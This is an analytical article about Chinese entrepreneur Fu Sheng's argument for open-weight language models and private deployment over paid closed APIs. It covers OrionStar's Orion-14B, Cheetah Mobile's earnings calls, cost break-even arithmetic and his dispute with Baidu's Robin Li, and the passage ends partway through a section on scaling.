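# Fu Sheng's case for open-source large language models over closed ones

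## Who Fu Sheng is and how he came to open models, 2023 to January 2024

Fu Sheng (傅盛) is a Chinese entrepreneur who is chairman and chief executive of Cheetah Mobile, a Beijing software company listed in New York, and founder of its robotics subsidiary, OrionStar. In debates about AI, he is known for arguing that a company that wants to use a large language model should usually download one and run it itself rather than pay a provider for access to a closed one. His own statements have been more cautious than the headlines about him. In July 2024, the technology outlet TMTPost quoted him harshly criticizing paid closed models, but also saying he was "not entirely inclined towards the open-source camp".

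### Open and closed models

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. Training produces a list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their weights private. Their customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets the customer's software send text to the provider's servers and receive an answer, usually at a price per token (a word or piece of a word). A model sold this way is called a closed model. The developer of an open model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

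A company that has the file can use private deployment, running the model on servers or a private cloud it controls so that its documents and customer records stay within the company. It can also more easily do fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as past customer-service conversations, to suit the model to one task. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but the fine-tuned model stays on their machines.

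An early Chinese example is ChatGLM-6B, whose weights Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu put on the code-sharing site GitHub on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. According to 钛媒体's *中国大模型简史03* (a history of China's LLMs), the model had 6.2 billion parameters and needed about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory. Within little more than a week, a compressed version was available that needed about 6 gigabytes. The licence at first allowed only non-commercial research, but Zhipu opened the model to registered businesses in mid-July.

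Fu and the Chinese press call such models "open source" (开源). In ordinary software, the term means that anyone may read, change and reuse the source code. The nearest equivalent for an LLM would be the training data and training code, but developers seldom publish those. They publish the finished weights and enough code to run them, which is why 钛媒体 uses the more exact term "open weights". The licence may further restrict how people can use the model. Much of this community built on Meta's first LLaMA, released in February 2023, but the lawyers 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2023) warned Chinese developers in *生成式人工智能* ("Generative AI") that it was not a freely usable open-source project and that breaching its terms carried legal risks.

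### From security software to robots

Fu made his name in consumer software. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Fu Sheng*, he spent five years at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, where he ran the software group and led development of its 360 Safe Guard program. He joined the venture capital firm Matrix Partners China in 2008 and founded the software company Conew (可牛, also written Keniu) in 2009. On 10 November 2010 Conew merged with Kingsoft Security, and Fu became chief executive of the combined business. It became Cheetah Mobile in March 2014 and listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 8 May. Its phone-cleaning app, Clean Master, passed a billion downloads.

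Cheetah once lost 80% of its revenue overnight, according to an interview in 虎嗅's *傅盛谈AI时代* (2026) ("Fu Sheng on the AI era"). Fu had declared the company "All in AI" in 2016, the year he founded OrionStar, which makes wheeled service robots for tasks such as greeting visitors and carrying dishes. He conceded in the same interview that in the ten years since, he has had no hit product to match those of the PC and mobile eras.

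For most of that time Cheetah held a minority stake in OrionStar. On 4 December 2023 Cheetah Mobile (2023) announced that it had bought a further 35.17% for about US$37.6 million in cash, raising its stake from 37.74% to 72.91%. Cheetah could now count OrionStar's sales as its own. TheFly reported that the sellers included Fu, who received about $1.1 million and ceased to be a direct shareholder. In Cheetah's annual results, Fu told investors in March 2024 that the deal gave the company access to every stage of the business, from the models themselves to the products customers use (Cheetah Mobile, 2024).

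Fu has a commercial interest in his argument. His company sells applications and robots built on models it trains itself or adapts from open ones. A good free model lowers its costs, and a client who decides against a closed API is a possible customer. On the June 2024 earnings call, transcribed by MarketBeat (2024), he gave two examples of this work: a question-answering feature for a university's app and a service that helps residents of Yingshan apply for housing funds. By then he was steering the whole company towards business clients, with privately deployed models as a main selling point.

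Fu was recommending the kind of product he sold at a time when he needed it to sell, though the sums involved were not large. Cheetah's "AI and others" segment, which also includes advertising agency and cloud services, brought in RMB219.4 million in 2023, about a third of revenue. Its share reached 42.7% in the first quarter of 2024, when the figures included OrionStar's robots (Cheetah Mobile, 2024). In the first half of 2023, the segment had an operating loss of RMB99.9 million on revenue of RMB101.7 million (Cheetah Mobile, 2023).

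### The quarrel with Allen Zhu

Fu first drew wide attention on LLMs in a dispute about ChatGPT's effect on start-ups, not about openness. In March 2023 Allen Zhu (Zhu Xiaohu, 朱啸虎), managing partner of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures and an early backer of the ride-hailing company Didi, said at an event that ChatGPT was so powerful that it was bad for start-ups. The media reduced this to advice that founders should give up hope of raising money for two or three years. Three months later, according to DoNews' *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* (2026) ("Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?"), Fu reposted the story and commented that half of Silicon Valley's start-ups had formed around ChatGPT, yet Chinese investors could still be so "fearlessly ignorant". The two men then argued about it on WeChat.

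Accounts of their disagreement differ slightly. Jiang's *Amid China's AI investment fever*, a report for the South China Morning Post, focuses on Zhu's worry that ChatGPT could outperform many of the applications start-ups were selling. DoNews gives more emphasis to his doubts about start-ups that build their own general-purpose models. Fu thought Zhu was underrating the opportunity. Zhu answered that people should not have blind faith in general-purpose models, and added that he was China's most active early investor in specialised generative AI.

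Fu and Zhu probably agreed more than their insults suggest. In an interview for Huawei's *Small companies should embrace AI, says VC investor Allen Zhu*, Zhu told small firms to "embrace ChatGPT immediately" or go out of business. He was advising them to build on the new models, as Fu wanted founders to do. Fu's evidence in June 2023 was that many companies were building on a closed model. If he already thought open models were a better foundation, he did not say so then.

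In September 2026, DoNews judged that Zhu's scepticism about the returns on model companies had been wrong, since Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public and his fund had missed both. DoNews still considered his question about who would pay for the models fair, because Anthropic was the only model developer publicly reported to have turned a profit. Neither point concerns the choice between open and closed models.

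### Llama 2

Fu's earliest known remark on open models dates from 24 July 2023, six days after Meta released Llama 2. Unlike the first LLaMA, Llama 2 could be used commercially without a licensing fee. Qian (2023), in *Meta’s Llama 2 Is Free But ChatGPT Is More Powerful*, a report for Yicai Global, asked Chinese industry figures what the release meant. Fu said that application developers would gain first, because they could now offer their customers an LLM cheaply. He also said that the answers of the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, were "already on par with ChatGPT 3.5", and that many companies' heavy investments in their own LLMs were losing value as a result.

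His case for open models begins here, with cost. His claim about quality only put the best open model level with the previous generation of closed ones, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March. He gave no test results to support it.

Qian also quoted an objection from a developer at a company that makes digital humans. The developer said an OpenAI customer could answer 100 people at once, while a company running Llama 2 would need more than 100 servers to do the same, not counting operation and maintenance. That number of servers looks much too high, since one server can process many requests in a batch. But the developer is right that free weights still need hardware and staff, and a firm with few users may pay more to run a model than to rent one.

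Fu did not emphasise open models to investors. He did not mention them in his August 2023 statement on the half-year results, though he promised more spending on AI technology and products. He also did not mention them in his comment of 12 January 2024, when Cheetah Mobile (2024) announced a further US$16.7 million investment in OrionStar and described the subsidiary as developing an LLM independently. The licence under which OrionStar gave that model away is dated 21 January, nine days later.

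### Orion-14B

Orion-14B is a family of models with 14.4 billion parameters each. OrionStar's technical report, *Orion-14B* (2024), describes a base model and a chat version fine-tuned from it. The base model was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, over 90% of them English and Chinese and more than 5% Japanese and Korean. Other versions handle long documents, answer questions from a company's own files, or call other software.

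OrionStar trained the weights from scratch but took the design from Llama 2, with two main changes. It widened some of the internal layers and enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 84,608. The larger vocabulary matters for Chinese customers because every token takes computing time. Going by the compression figures in the report, Llama 2 splits a simplified Chinese text into about two and a half times as many tokens as Orion-14B does.

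The fine-tuning also relied on other people's work. OrionStar's annotators wrote about 220,000 prompt-response pairs, which the company considered too few. It added 630,000 from public datasets, about three quarters of the final 850,000. Before adding them, it removed personal information and near-duplicates, and kept only examples that a language model graded 7 or higher on a scale of 1 to 10. Several of these datasets (OpenOrca, UltraChat, WildChat) consist largely of answers by OpenAI's models, so OrionStar's model was trained partly on the output of closed models.

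The hardware was 88 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's H100 training chip made for the Chinese market. OrionStar gives a speed of 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per GPU per second but no training time, which is easy to work out:

- At 4,000 tokens, 88 GPUs process 352,000 tokens a second, and 2.5 trillion tokens take about 7.1 million seconds, or 82 days.
- At 5,000 tokens, they process 440,000 a second, and the run takes about 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days.

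That is roughly 139,000 to 174,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $280,000 to $350,000, excluding staff, data, failed runs and fine-tuning. The training schedule in the report stops at about 2 trillion tokens, not 2.5 trillion. If the run ended there, it took 53 to 66 days. A company of Cheetah's size could afford this, though the amount was small compared with what the leading laboratories were spending.

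OrionStar compared the base model with open models of 13 to 20 billion parameters, using published scores for the competitors. All the figures are percentages and are of historical interest only.

| Test | Orion-14B | Qwen-14B | InternLM-20B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge, English) | 69.9 | 67.9 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| C-Eval (exam questions, Chinese) | 72.9 | 71.7 | 58.8 | 41.4 |
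| Gaokao (Chinese college entrance exam) | 62.1 | 62.5 | 45.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 56.5 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 45.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.5 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Average over the OpenCompass test suite | 64.3 | 62.4 | 59.4 | 47.3 |

Orion-14B was far ahead of Llama 2 13B on most of these and slightly ahead of Qwen-14B, Alibaba's open model. Results for the Orion and Qwen chat versions were mixed. Qwen's scored higher on MMLU (66.4 to 61.7) and on AlignBench, a test of Chinese conversation, while Orion's scored higher on MT-Bench, the English counterpart to AlignBench. The two were nearly tied when 14 annotators compared anonymous answers to 3,562 questions, with 1,172 wins and 899 losses for Orion's chat model and 1,101 wins and 869 losses for Qwen's.

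*Orion-14B* describes an experiment that suggests benchmark scores may mean little. Before training, OrionStar had removed texts that resembled the test questions. It then put some of them back, leaving out exact copies, and trained the model on another 200 billion tokens that included them. The model's score rose from 69.9 to 85.4 on MMLU and from 72.9 to 92.7 on C-Eval, both above the figures listed for GPT-4. These scores don't show that a 14-billion-parameter model had overtaken GPT-4. OrionStar warned that leaderboard positions can mislead, and the same warning applies to any claim that open models have caught up with closed ones based on a benchmark.

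The specialised versions matter more to Fu's later argument than the general scores. The model card, OrionStar's *Orion-14B-Chat*, compares them with GPT-4 on tests that OrionStar built itself. The version for answering from supplied documents scored 87 for the quality of its responses, against 94 for GPT-4, and 71 against 86 for extracting data. The version for calling other software nearly matched GPT-4 at recognising what the user wanted (92.5 to 95) and did better at noticing when no call was necessary (90 to 70). A company's own tests tend to favour its models, so these results are weak evidence for the kind of claim Fu would go on to make, that a small open model can be good enough for a particular job. A compressed version lost about one point on most tests and took up 8.3 gigabytes instead of 28, small enough for a single high-end consumer graphics card. The card ends with a sales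 hotline for companies that want LLM applications.

The release was open in the limited sense of open weights. OrionStar put the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and the weights under its own agreement, which appears with its *Orion-14B Model Commercial License Application* (2024). OrionStar charges no royalty but can revoke the permission. Commercial users must first register through an online form, and they receive the licence at once. Nobody may use the models for military purposes. One clause still refers to "Yi Series Models", a family of open models from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, so OrionStar seems to have borrowed the text of its licence as well. On the *Orion-14B* page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a reader called the licensing misleading because GitHub showed "Apache" when only the code was under that licence.

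## Why he tells companies to run models on their own servers

Fu made the business case for private deployment on 7 June 2024, during Cheetah's first earnings call since November 2021. Several analysts asked why a company would need it.

The English record of his answers is unreliable. Fu answered in Chinese, and an AI interpreter that Cheetah had built translated his answers into English. In the English text of StatementDog's *Cheetah Mobile Inc (CMCM) 2024 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call, he says that a model with 300 billion parameters can meet most companies' needs. In the Chinese text of MarketBeat's *Cheetah Mobile Q1 2024 Earnings Report* (2024), the figure is 300亿, which is 30 billion.

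### Small models

In his prepared remarks, Fu said Cheetah was concentrating on models of about 10 billion parameters. Companies could run them on a private cloud at lower cost, and Cheetah could avoid large upfront spending on GPUs. Answering questions later, he raised the size that would basically satisfy most companies to 30 billion. Cheetah could offer clients its own Orion-14B, which he said the authorities had approved for large-scale rollout. Cheetah was also fine-tuning nearly all the leading open models to give clients a choice.

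Fu told one analyst that a model of Orion's size would need a single higher-end server and told another that two servers would be enough, and both estimates are reasonable. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 14.4 billion parameters needs 28.8 gigabytes of memory for its weights. At 4 bits it needs 7.2 gigabytes, though OrionStar's compressed version takes up slightly more, probably because some of its layers stay at higher precision. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 60 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU and leaves some room for working memory, which grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations. A 100-billion-parameter model needs 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, or at least three such GPUs.

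Fu offered little evidence that a model that small is good enough. He said that Cheetah had reached about 97% accuracy on a question-answering system for a client, but he did not describe the questions or say who marked the answers.

Fu's better argument was that the difficulty lies in fitting a model to a company's work. He said Cheetah had found that even OpenAI's models left many companies dissatisfied when used only to answer questions on specialist knowledge. Training on internet text doesn't cover a company's internal documents or what its staff need, so Cheetah wrote what Fu called an application suite, which connects the model to the client's own systems. In his example, someone asks how to obtain an official document. The model explains which papers are necessary and requests an ID number, which the application looks up in the client's database.

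If most of the value is in that connecting software, a company loses little by choosing a smaller model. The argument works well for an enquiry desk. It is weaker for jobs such as analysing a contract or writing a program, where the result depends mostly on the model and a better one may be worth paying for.

Ritchie Sun of HSBC asked whether the next generation of models would make Cheetah's work for a client obsolete. Fu thought it would not, because most companies have too little data for large-scale fine-tuning to change a model much, so little is lost when a new model arrives. The application suite connects to the model through prompts and a fairly stable API, and it should work better with a stronger model. He said Cheetah particularly welcomed the latest open releases for this reason. He also expected that for a long time no company would be able to simply install a model and start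 using it.

The small-model strategy also suited Cheetah's position. Wei Fang of Mizuho asked how the company would cope with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Fu replied that he was not very worried, because Cheetah was training only small models and the market already had enough language models. Cheetah was still working on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, but it would not be much larger than Orion-14B. More of the company's training would then go into robots. This plan relied on other developers continuing to give good models away.

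The plan was costly even without large GPU purchases. Cheetah Mobile was renting GPUs, and its headcount had risen from about 720 to about 860 in a year. The company reported an operating loss of RMB80.6 million for the first quarter of 2024, up from RMB42.3 million a year earlier, and attributed the increase to staff and robot hardware costs that came with OrionStar.

### The question from Bank of America

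Miranda Zhuang of Bank of America asked why a company would still want private deployment, and what margin Cheetah made on it. She said Chinese cloud providers had tried custom projects for individual clients in earlier years, with poor results, and had been cutting back on them. They were now selling standard models with tools for adapting them, and were lowering prices, in some cases to zero.

Fu's main reason was data security. To get real use out of a model, a company has to send it internal documents, some of them sensitive. He added that models get their abilities from data, and that once developers have used up the internet, companies' internal files will be another important source. He was describing a fear that providers want to train on their customers' files, though he did not quite accuse them of it. He said basically every company above a certain size was asking for private deployment.

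Fu distinguished two ways for a company to run its own copy of a model. Clients with high security needs put the model on their internal network. Others rent cloud servers and run a copy that nobody else can use, with their data kept apart from other customers'.

Custom projects have a poor record, and Fu admitted that he did not know the cloud providers' business well. He thought Cheetah's projects would be easier to repeat because an LLM already contains a lot of specialist knowledge, so a supplier needs less preparation to enter an unfamiliar industry. His example was the Yingshan service for housing funds, the compulsory savings accounts that Chinese employees can draw on to buy a home. The first installation took a long time, but the second customer's took two to three weeks. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and housing funds are probably more alike than most companies are.

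Fu did not give a profit margin. He said Cheetah was still building showcase projects and not paying much attention to profit, though it hoped to share revenue with partners. He later told Boris Van of Bernstein that private deployment was "not difficult at all" and that hardly any company in this market could claim an unbeatable technical advantage. That favors customers more than Cheetah, since a client with competent engineers could do the installation itself.

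### When a company's own server is cheaper

Zhuang asked this during a price war. Baidu, for example, had made two of its smaller closed models free on 21 May. In August, the research firm Gartner (2024) reported in *中国大语言模型启动价格战* ("China's large language models start a price war") that several Chinese providers had cut the price of API access to their models by more than 90%.

Fu replied that most of the free models were open ones, which his customers wanted to run privately anyway. On cost he was cautious. For a company that uses a model heavily, he said, its own machine still has some advantage, although token prices are falling. (A month later TMTPost quoted him calling paid closed models a "stupid tax".)

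A simple calculation shows how much depends on the word "heavily". Suppose that an API costs *p* dollars per million tokens. A company with its own server pays a fixed amount *F* each month, however little it uses the machine, plus a running cost of *c* per million tokens, mostly for electricity. The two options cost the same at a monthly volume, in millions of tokens, of

*V* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

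Above that volume the server is cheaper. If the API price falls to the running cost or below, the server is never cheaper.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Let the server cost $3,000 a month and the running cost be $0.10 per million tokens.

| API price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Requests per employee per working day |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 1.6 billion tokens | about 40 |
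| $0.20 | 30 billion tokens | 750 |

The last column assumes a company with 1,000 employees, 20 working days a month and 2,000 tokens per request, including any documents the model reads. Forty requests a day is a lot for an office worker, but an automated customer-service system could generate the rest. Hardly any company of that size would reach 750 a day per employee. A 90% price cut raises the break-even volume 19-fold in this example because the running cost is half the new price.

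Thirty billion tokens a month is also about 11,600 a second, day and night, and a private server is rarely that busy. Deloitte (2024), in a report written with Alibaba, put the utilisation of computing resources at about 40% in public clouds and no more than 5% in private ones. The figures cover all kinds of computing, and Alibaba sells public cloud services, so the comparison may well be biased against private servers. The underlying point is still sound, because a provider can fill its machines with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own server is mostly idle after staff go home.

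The price war therefore seriously weakened the cost argument for private deployment. In Fu's favour, a price set to win customers may not last, and a company that buys a server is protected if the price rises again. The calculation also assumes that the API and the server offer models of similar quality. A company paying for a large closed model to do work a small one could handle has a high *p*, and could save a lot by switching to a small model on its own server. But it could get most of that saving by renting a small model instead.

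A company could also rent an open model. Anyone may host a model whose licence allows it, so cloud providers can compete to sell access to the same open weights. Cheap APIs therefore weaken the case for a company running a model on its own servers, but not the case for using an open one.

Gartner expected the price cuts to have very little effect on companies in the short term, because deployment options were limited and most companies were at an early stage of adoption. It forecast that companies would gradually move their AI work from their own premises to the cloud for the lower prices, greater flexibility and faster innovation. This forecast only partly conflicts with Fu's advice, because a client could move to the cloud by renting machines there and running a private copy of an open model, and still be a customer for what Cheetah was selling.

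### Data security

A company whose rules forbid it to send documents to an outside model can't use the API at any price, so it only has to decide whether the server is worth its cost. This makes data security the more durable part of Fu's argument. Chinese companies were also used to working this way. Deloitte described private cloud as the country's main computing infrastructure, though it considered this a transitional form.

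Fu probably overstated how widespread demand for private deployment was. He judged it by the customers Cheetah met, and a company that sells private deployment mostly meets people who want it.

Fu's two versions of private deployment also differ in how well they protect a company's documents. On an internal network, the documents never leave the company. In a rented cloud, they sit on another company's machines, and the client relies on the cloud provider's contract and technical controls to keep them separate. A customer of a closed API also relies on a contract, which can forbid the provider to train on the customer's data. The rented cloud is still safer because the model's developer never receives the documents, but the difference is smaller than Fu made it sound.

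The argument also doesn't strictly require an open model, because the developer of a closed model can install it on a client's servers if willing. With open weights, the client doesn't need the developer's cooperation and can choose among many suppliers or do without one.

### Cheetah's results after the call

Fu told investors to expect the "AI and others" segment to grow from 43% of revenue to about 50% by the end of 2024. Cheetah Mobile acknowledged that most of the segment's growth in the first quarter had come from delivering more robots.

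The segment's revenue grew 84.7% in 2025, according to the annual results Cheetah Mobile (2026) published in March. Approximate figures for 2024 can be calculated from the growth rates.

| Period | Total revenue (RMB million) | Segment | Segment revenue (RMB million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2024 | 190.3 | AI and others | 81.3 | 42.7% |
| 2024 | about 807 | AI and others | about 290 | about 36% |
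| 2025 | 1,150.4 | AI and others | about 535 | 46.5% |
| First quarter 2026 | 259.0 | Robotics and others | 51.2 | 19.8% |

The segment's share of revenue was lower for all of 2024 than for the first quarter of that year. Either the share fell during the year or Cheetah later moved some revenue between segments. The segment still made up less than half of revenue in 2025.

The company's finances improved in that time. Cheetah Mobile (2025) reported that total revenue rose 57.5% in the second quarter of 2025, and in the third quarter it announced its first quarterly operating profit in six years. Fu attributed part of the second-quarter growth to the older internet business, which was moving to subscriptions.

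How much private deployment contributed is unclear because Cheetah's segment results do not show it separately. Cheetah began reporting robotics as its own segment in the first quarter of 2026, so the last row of the table is not comparable with the others. Cheetah Mobile (2026) reported that robotics revenue grew 175.9% in a year, and The Motley Fool's *Cheetah Mobile (CMCM) Q1 2026 Earnings Transcript* (2026) adds that the segment's adjusted operating loss narrowed by 57%. This fits Fu's June 2024 description of the long-term business as selling robots with services on top.

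Cheetah also highlighted RMB46.8 million from cloud and AI infrastructure services that quarter, up 68.3%. Its subsidiary Juyun resells other companies' cloud services and, according to Cheetah's company history, joined the top tier of Amazon Web Services partners in 2025. So while Fu was telling companies to run their own models, part of his group was earning a growing income from helping them use Amazon's servers. Some of those clients may be running private copies of open models there, as he recommended, but Cheetah does not publish a breakdown.

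## The 2024 dispute over whether paid closed models are worth the money

While Cheetah was selling private copies of open models, Robin Li (李彦宏), founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, was telling people that such models had little commercial use. He made his case for closed models in an internal speech on 11 April 2024, repeated part of it in public that July, and extended it in a talk to staff that leaked in September. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, had an obvious interest, since it sold access to its own closed model, Ernie.

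### Robin Li's case for closed models

Li's April argument was mainly about money. "Being closed source allows us to make money," he said, in TechNode's translation, and he argued that only a company that makes money can attract computing resources and talent. He also thought that the best models in China and the United States were already closed, and that the open ones were mostly small and untested at scale.

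He also rejected the comparison with Linux, the free operating system that programmers around the world maintain together. Someone who finds a fault in Linux can read the code, correct the line and submit the correction. Nobody can do that with the largest Llama 2, which is a list of 70 billion numbers, because reading them doesn't show which ones cause a wrong answer. Li said that Meta asked outsiders to contribute data and code but was still the main developer, and that Llama was "not a co-developed product" (Liu, 2024, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*). He was largely right. People can fine-tune Llama, but combining two companies' fine-tuned copies into one better model is much harder than merging two corrections to a program.

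At the Harvard College China Forum the same month, Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), who runs 360, the security company where Fu once worked, called the claim that open models were inferior "nonsense". According to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024), many people took this as a reply to Li. An AI-generated summary published with the article describes a designer in Zhejiang who found closed models too expensive and too risky. At the end of 2023 he settled on Alibaba's open Qwen-72B, which he considered as accurate as the closed alternatives. This is only one user's impression, but he made a choice that Li thought made no commercial sense.

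In July Li also argued that a closed model is stronger than an open one with a similar number of parameters (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). An open model would therefore have to be larger to match it, which would make it slower and more expensive to run. Larger models do cost more to run, because a standard model uses every parameter for every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the calculation. Li gave no figures for the claim about strength, which is hard to check because developers of closed models often keep their parameter counts secret. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it weaker, so if closed models were better at a given size, it was because their developers had spent more on them or companies kept their best work private.

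Li's September talk was mostly about efficiency. Wallstreetcn's transcript, *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024), quotes him as saying that Baidu's customers share its machines and that the GPUs running Ernie are busy more than 90% of the time. A company that deploys an open model has to find enough work for its own GPUs, and Deloitte's estimate for private clouds suggests that most companies don't. Li added that people who chose Linux over Windows had already paid for the computer, so the free software saved them money. The main cost of using an LLM is the computing, which a free model doesn't include. He concluded that open models were useful for teaching and research but had no advantage in business.

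Like the price war, this weakens the case for running a model on one's own server but not the case for using an open one, which a cloud provider can host. According to Caixin's summary, Baidu's own development platform offered open models alongside closed ones. Publishing the weights can even help a developer that is short of computing power, because other companies can then serve the model on their machines. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

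Li also told his staff that the gap between models would widen. He said new models looked nearly equal to GPT-4o on published tests because their developers had guessed the questions, but still differed greatly in actual use. OrionStar's experiment with leaked test questions supports him on this point. He expected companies that invested for years to pull further ahead, and thought that even a six-month lead could give a company 70% of the market and a rival 10% or 20%, though he didn't explain where those figures came from.

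His argument about revenue also has a gap, because a developer can pay for a model out of another business. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* notes that Alibaba gives Qwen away and earns money from APIs, cloud services and computing, while a hedge fund finances the start-up DeepSeek, which had no near-term plan for profit. Such companies may not give models away indefinitely, but a customer that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer publishes no more.

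### Fu's interview in Shanghai

Fu and Li both attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, and Fu gave an interview to TMTPost. His views in it contradict Li's on several points, but he doesn't mention Li or Baidu, and nothing in the interview suggests that he was answering Li.

TMTPost published the interview in English on 8 July and quoted Fu as calling the paid closed model a sort of "stupid tax". The Chinese phrase was probably 智商税, literally "IQ tax", which is slang for money people waste because they don't know any better. One copy of TMTPost's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"* includes a Chinese text with a different phrase, but that text is a machine translation of the English. ChinaTalk quotes Li as saying the reverse, that "open source is a kind of IQ tax", because a customer who works out the costs will always choose a closed model.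 ChinaTalk doesn't date the remark, so it is unclear whether Li or Fu used the phrase first.

Fu told TMTPost that many companies were already using good open models for free. He called paying for a closed one a "fraudulent deal", especially for a company that spent millions a year on licences and API charges and ended up with a showpiece its employees couldn't use. He didn't name any such company.

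Fu argued that open models were improving quickly and were often sufficient, and that they had done well enough in specific situations in Cheetah's work for clients. He said closed models were expensive, needed a lot of computing power and raised concerns about data security, which was his main argument for private deployment. He also thought open models benefited from their many users, because researchers and small companies could all try them, creating a huge feedback network "like an army of ants". He added that open-source work had long been strong in speech recognition.

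Fu conceded that closed models "might be slightly better" because their developers had put so much money and manpower into them. He also acknowledged that open models had not surpassed GPT-4 in overall ability. He wanted both kinds to develop together and didn't expect either to fall far behind the other.

The first concession is close to Li's argument about money, and Fu made the same point in a speech reported in Moomoo's *猎豹移动傅盛* ("Cheetah Mobile's Fu Sheng"). He called ChatGPT a victory of technological faith. He said that training a large model was like alchemy, because nobody knows at the start what will come out, and that only a company that dared to believe and to spend could have built ChatGPT.

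Li and Fu disagreed about which kind of model to build on, but they agreed that applications matter more than models. At the conference Li said that both open and closed models were useless without applications, and Fu said that whichever model a company chose, the goal was to connect it to the company's real work.

### Paying for a model nobody uses

Fu's main example is a reason not to buy software without a plan for using it. A company could just as easily make the same mistake with an open model. It would save the licence fee but still pay for the hardware and installation.

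How the seller charges also matters, because an API priced by the token costs almost nothing if nobody uses it, while a company's own server costs money even when idle. A company that fears its staff won't use a model is therefore better off starting with a metered API, whether the model is open or closed. Fu's criticism fits better where a provider charges a large annual licence fee or sells a block of usage in advance.

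The price cuts of 2024 also made it hard for a company to spend millions on an API by accident. At $0.20 per million tokens, the lower of the two illustrative prices above, a million dollars buys 5 trillion tokens. Li said in September that Ernie was generating over a trillion tokens a day for all its users, so 5 trillion tokens would be up to five days of Ernie's entire output. A company whose employees can't use the model would use far fewer.

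The "stupid tax" argument now holds only against paying for more than one needs. A company that rents the most capable closed model to answer routine questions may well be wasting money. Fu doesn't seem to object to cheap closed models that people use. In 凤凰网财经's *傅盛：AI带来平权，比尔·盖茨也就用GPT5.5* (2026) ("Fu Sheng: AI brings equality; even Bill Gates just uses GPT-5.5"), he praised AI as an equaliser because anyone can pay the same $20 a month as Bill Gates.

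### Good enough and catching up

Fu's strongest argument in 2024 was that open models were already good enough for many jobs. This is different from claiming that they would catch up with closed models, and neither claim implies the other.

Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, and a company's enquiry desk needs a model that scores 60. The best open model scores 65 and the best closed one 80. A year later they score 70 and 95. The gap has grown from 15 points to 25, as Li predicted, but the open model is still good enough for the enquiry desk. Another company writes complicated software and needs a score of 85. If the scores had instead risen to 80 and 88, the gap would have shrunk to 8 points, but this company would still have to pay for the closed model.

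So Li could be right about the gap and Fu right about most customers. If so, they disagree about how many jobs are like the enquiry desk, and neither man offered data on that. Companies' needs also change, because once a better model can do a job that no model could do before, companies start to want that job done. A model that was sufficient last year may then no longer be.

Fu went further on 27 November 2024, at a media event held by Cheetah and its cloud subsidiary Juyun. Sina Technology's *Cheetah mobile's Fu Sheng* reports him saying that existing models were good enough to support many applications and could solve a significant portion of problems even if they stopped improving. He predicted an explosion of AI applications in 2025. If he was right, a lead in ability was worth less to customers than the closed developers hoped. But he was talking about language models in general, so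 a boom built on cheap closed APIs would also have fulfilled his forecast.

### The army of ants

Fu's ecosystem argument is his only explanation of why being open would make models improve faster. It depends on feedback reaching someone who can use it, which doesn't happen automatically.

A closed provider runs the model on its own machines, so it can see where requests fail and, if its contracts allow, use them to train the next version. The developer of an open model can't see what happens on other people's computers. Fu was also advising companies to run models privately to keep their data inside, and a model on an internal network sends no feedback to anyone. Cheetah's clients that followed this advice could therefore contribute less to the network he was describing.

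Some people do share useful work back, including compressed models (such as a version of ChatGLM-6B), training data, research papers and faster software for running models. OrionStar built Orion-14B partly from such work, then published a report and weights that others could use. This gives open models an advantage over a model that only one company can study. But much of the shared work makes existing models cheaper or better suited to a task, which helps users more than it helps the next open model overtake its closed rivals. Closed developers can also use the published methods.

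The ecosystem grew quickly after the interview:

- The Shanghai outlet Xinmin (2025) reported that developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen by 25 February 2025.
- ModelScope, a model-sharing site that Alibaba helped to found, offered over 4,000 models in mid-2024, according to Caixin's summary. ModelScope (2026) itself put the number at over 170,000 in April 2026, with Baidu by then among the companies represented there.

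These figures show that many people were adapting open models, but not how much their work improved the next Qwen. Many of the derived models are probably small variations that few people use.

Speech recognition is a fair precedent for open models being good enough, but a less convincing one for Fu's argument about the ants. Fu didn't name a system, but one of the best-known open speech models is Whisper, which OpenAI trained and published in 2022. Millions of people could use it because one well-funded company gave it away, and the same was true of Llama. A transcript also can't be better than correct, so once an open system makes few mistakes, a customer gains little from a better one. Programming and research have no such limit, so a better model may continue to be worth more.

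### Slower scaling and scarce data

Fu was also optimistic because he thought the leaders' progress was slowing. Developers had relied on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as they add parameters, training data and computing power. Each further improvement requires much larger increases than the last. If errors fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for example, cutting them by a tenth would take about eight times as much computing power.

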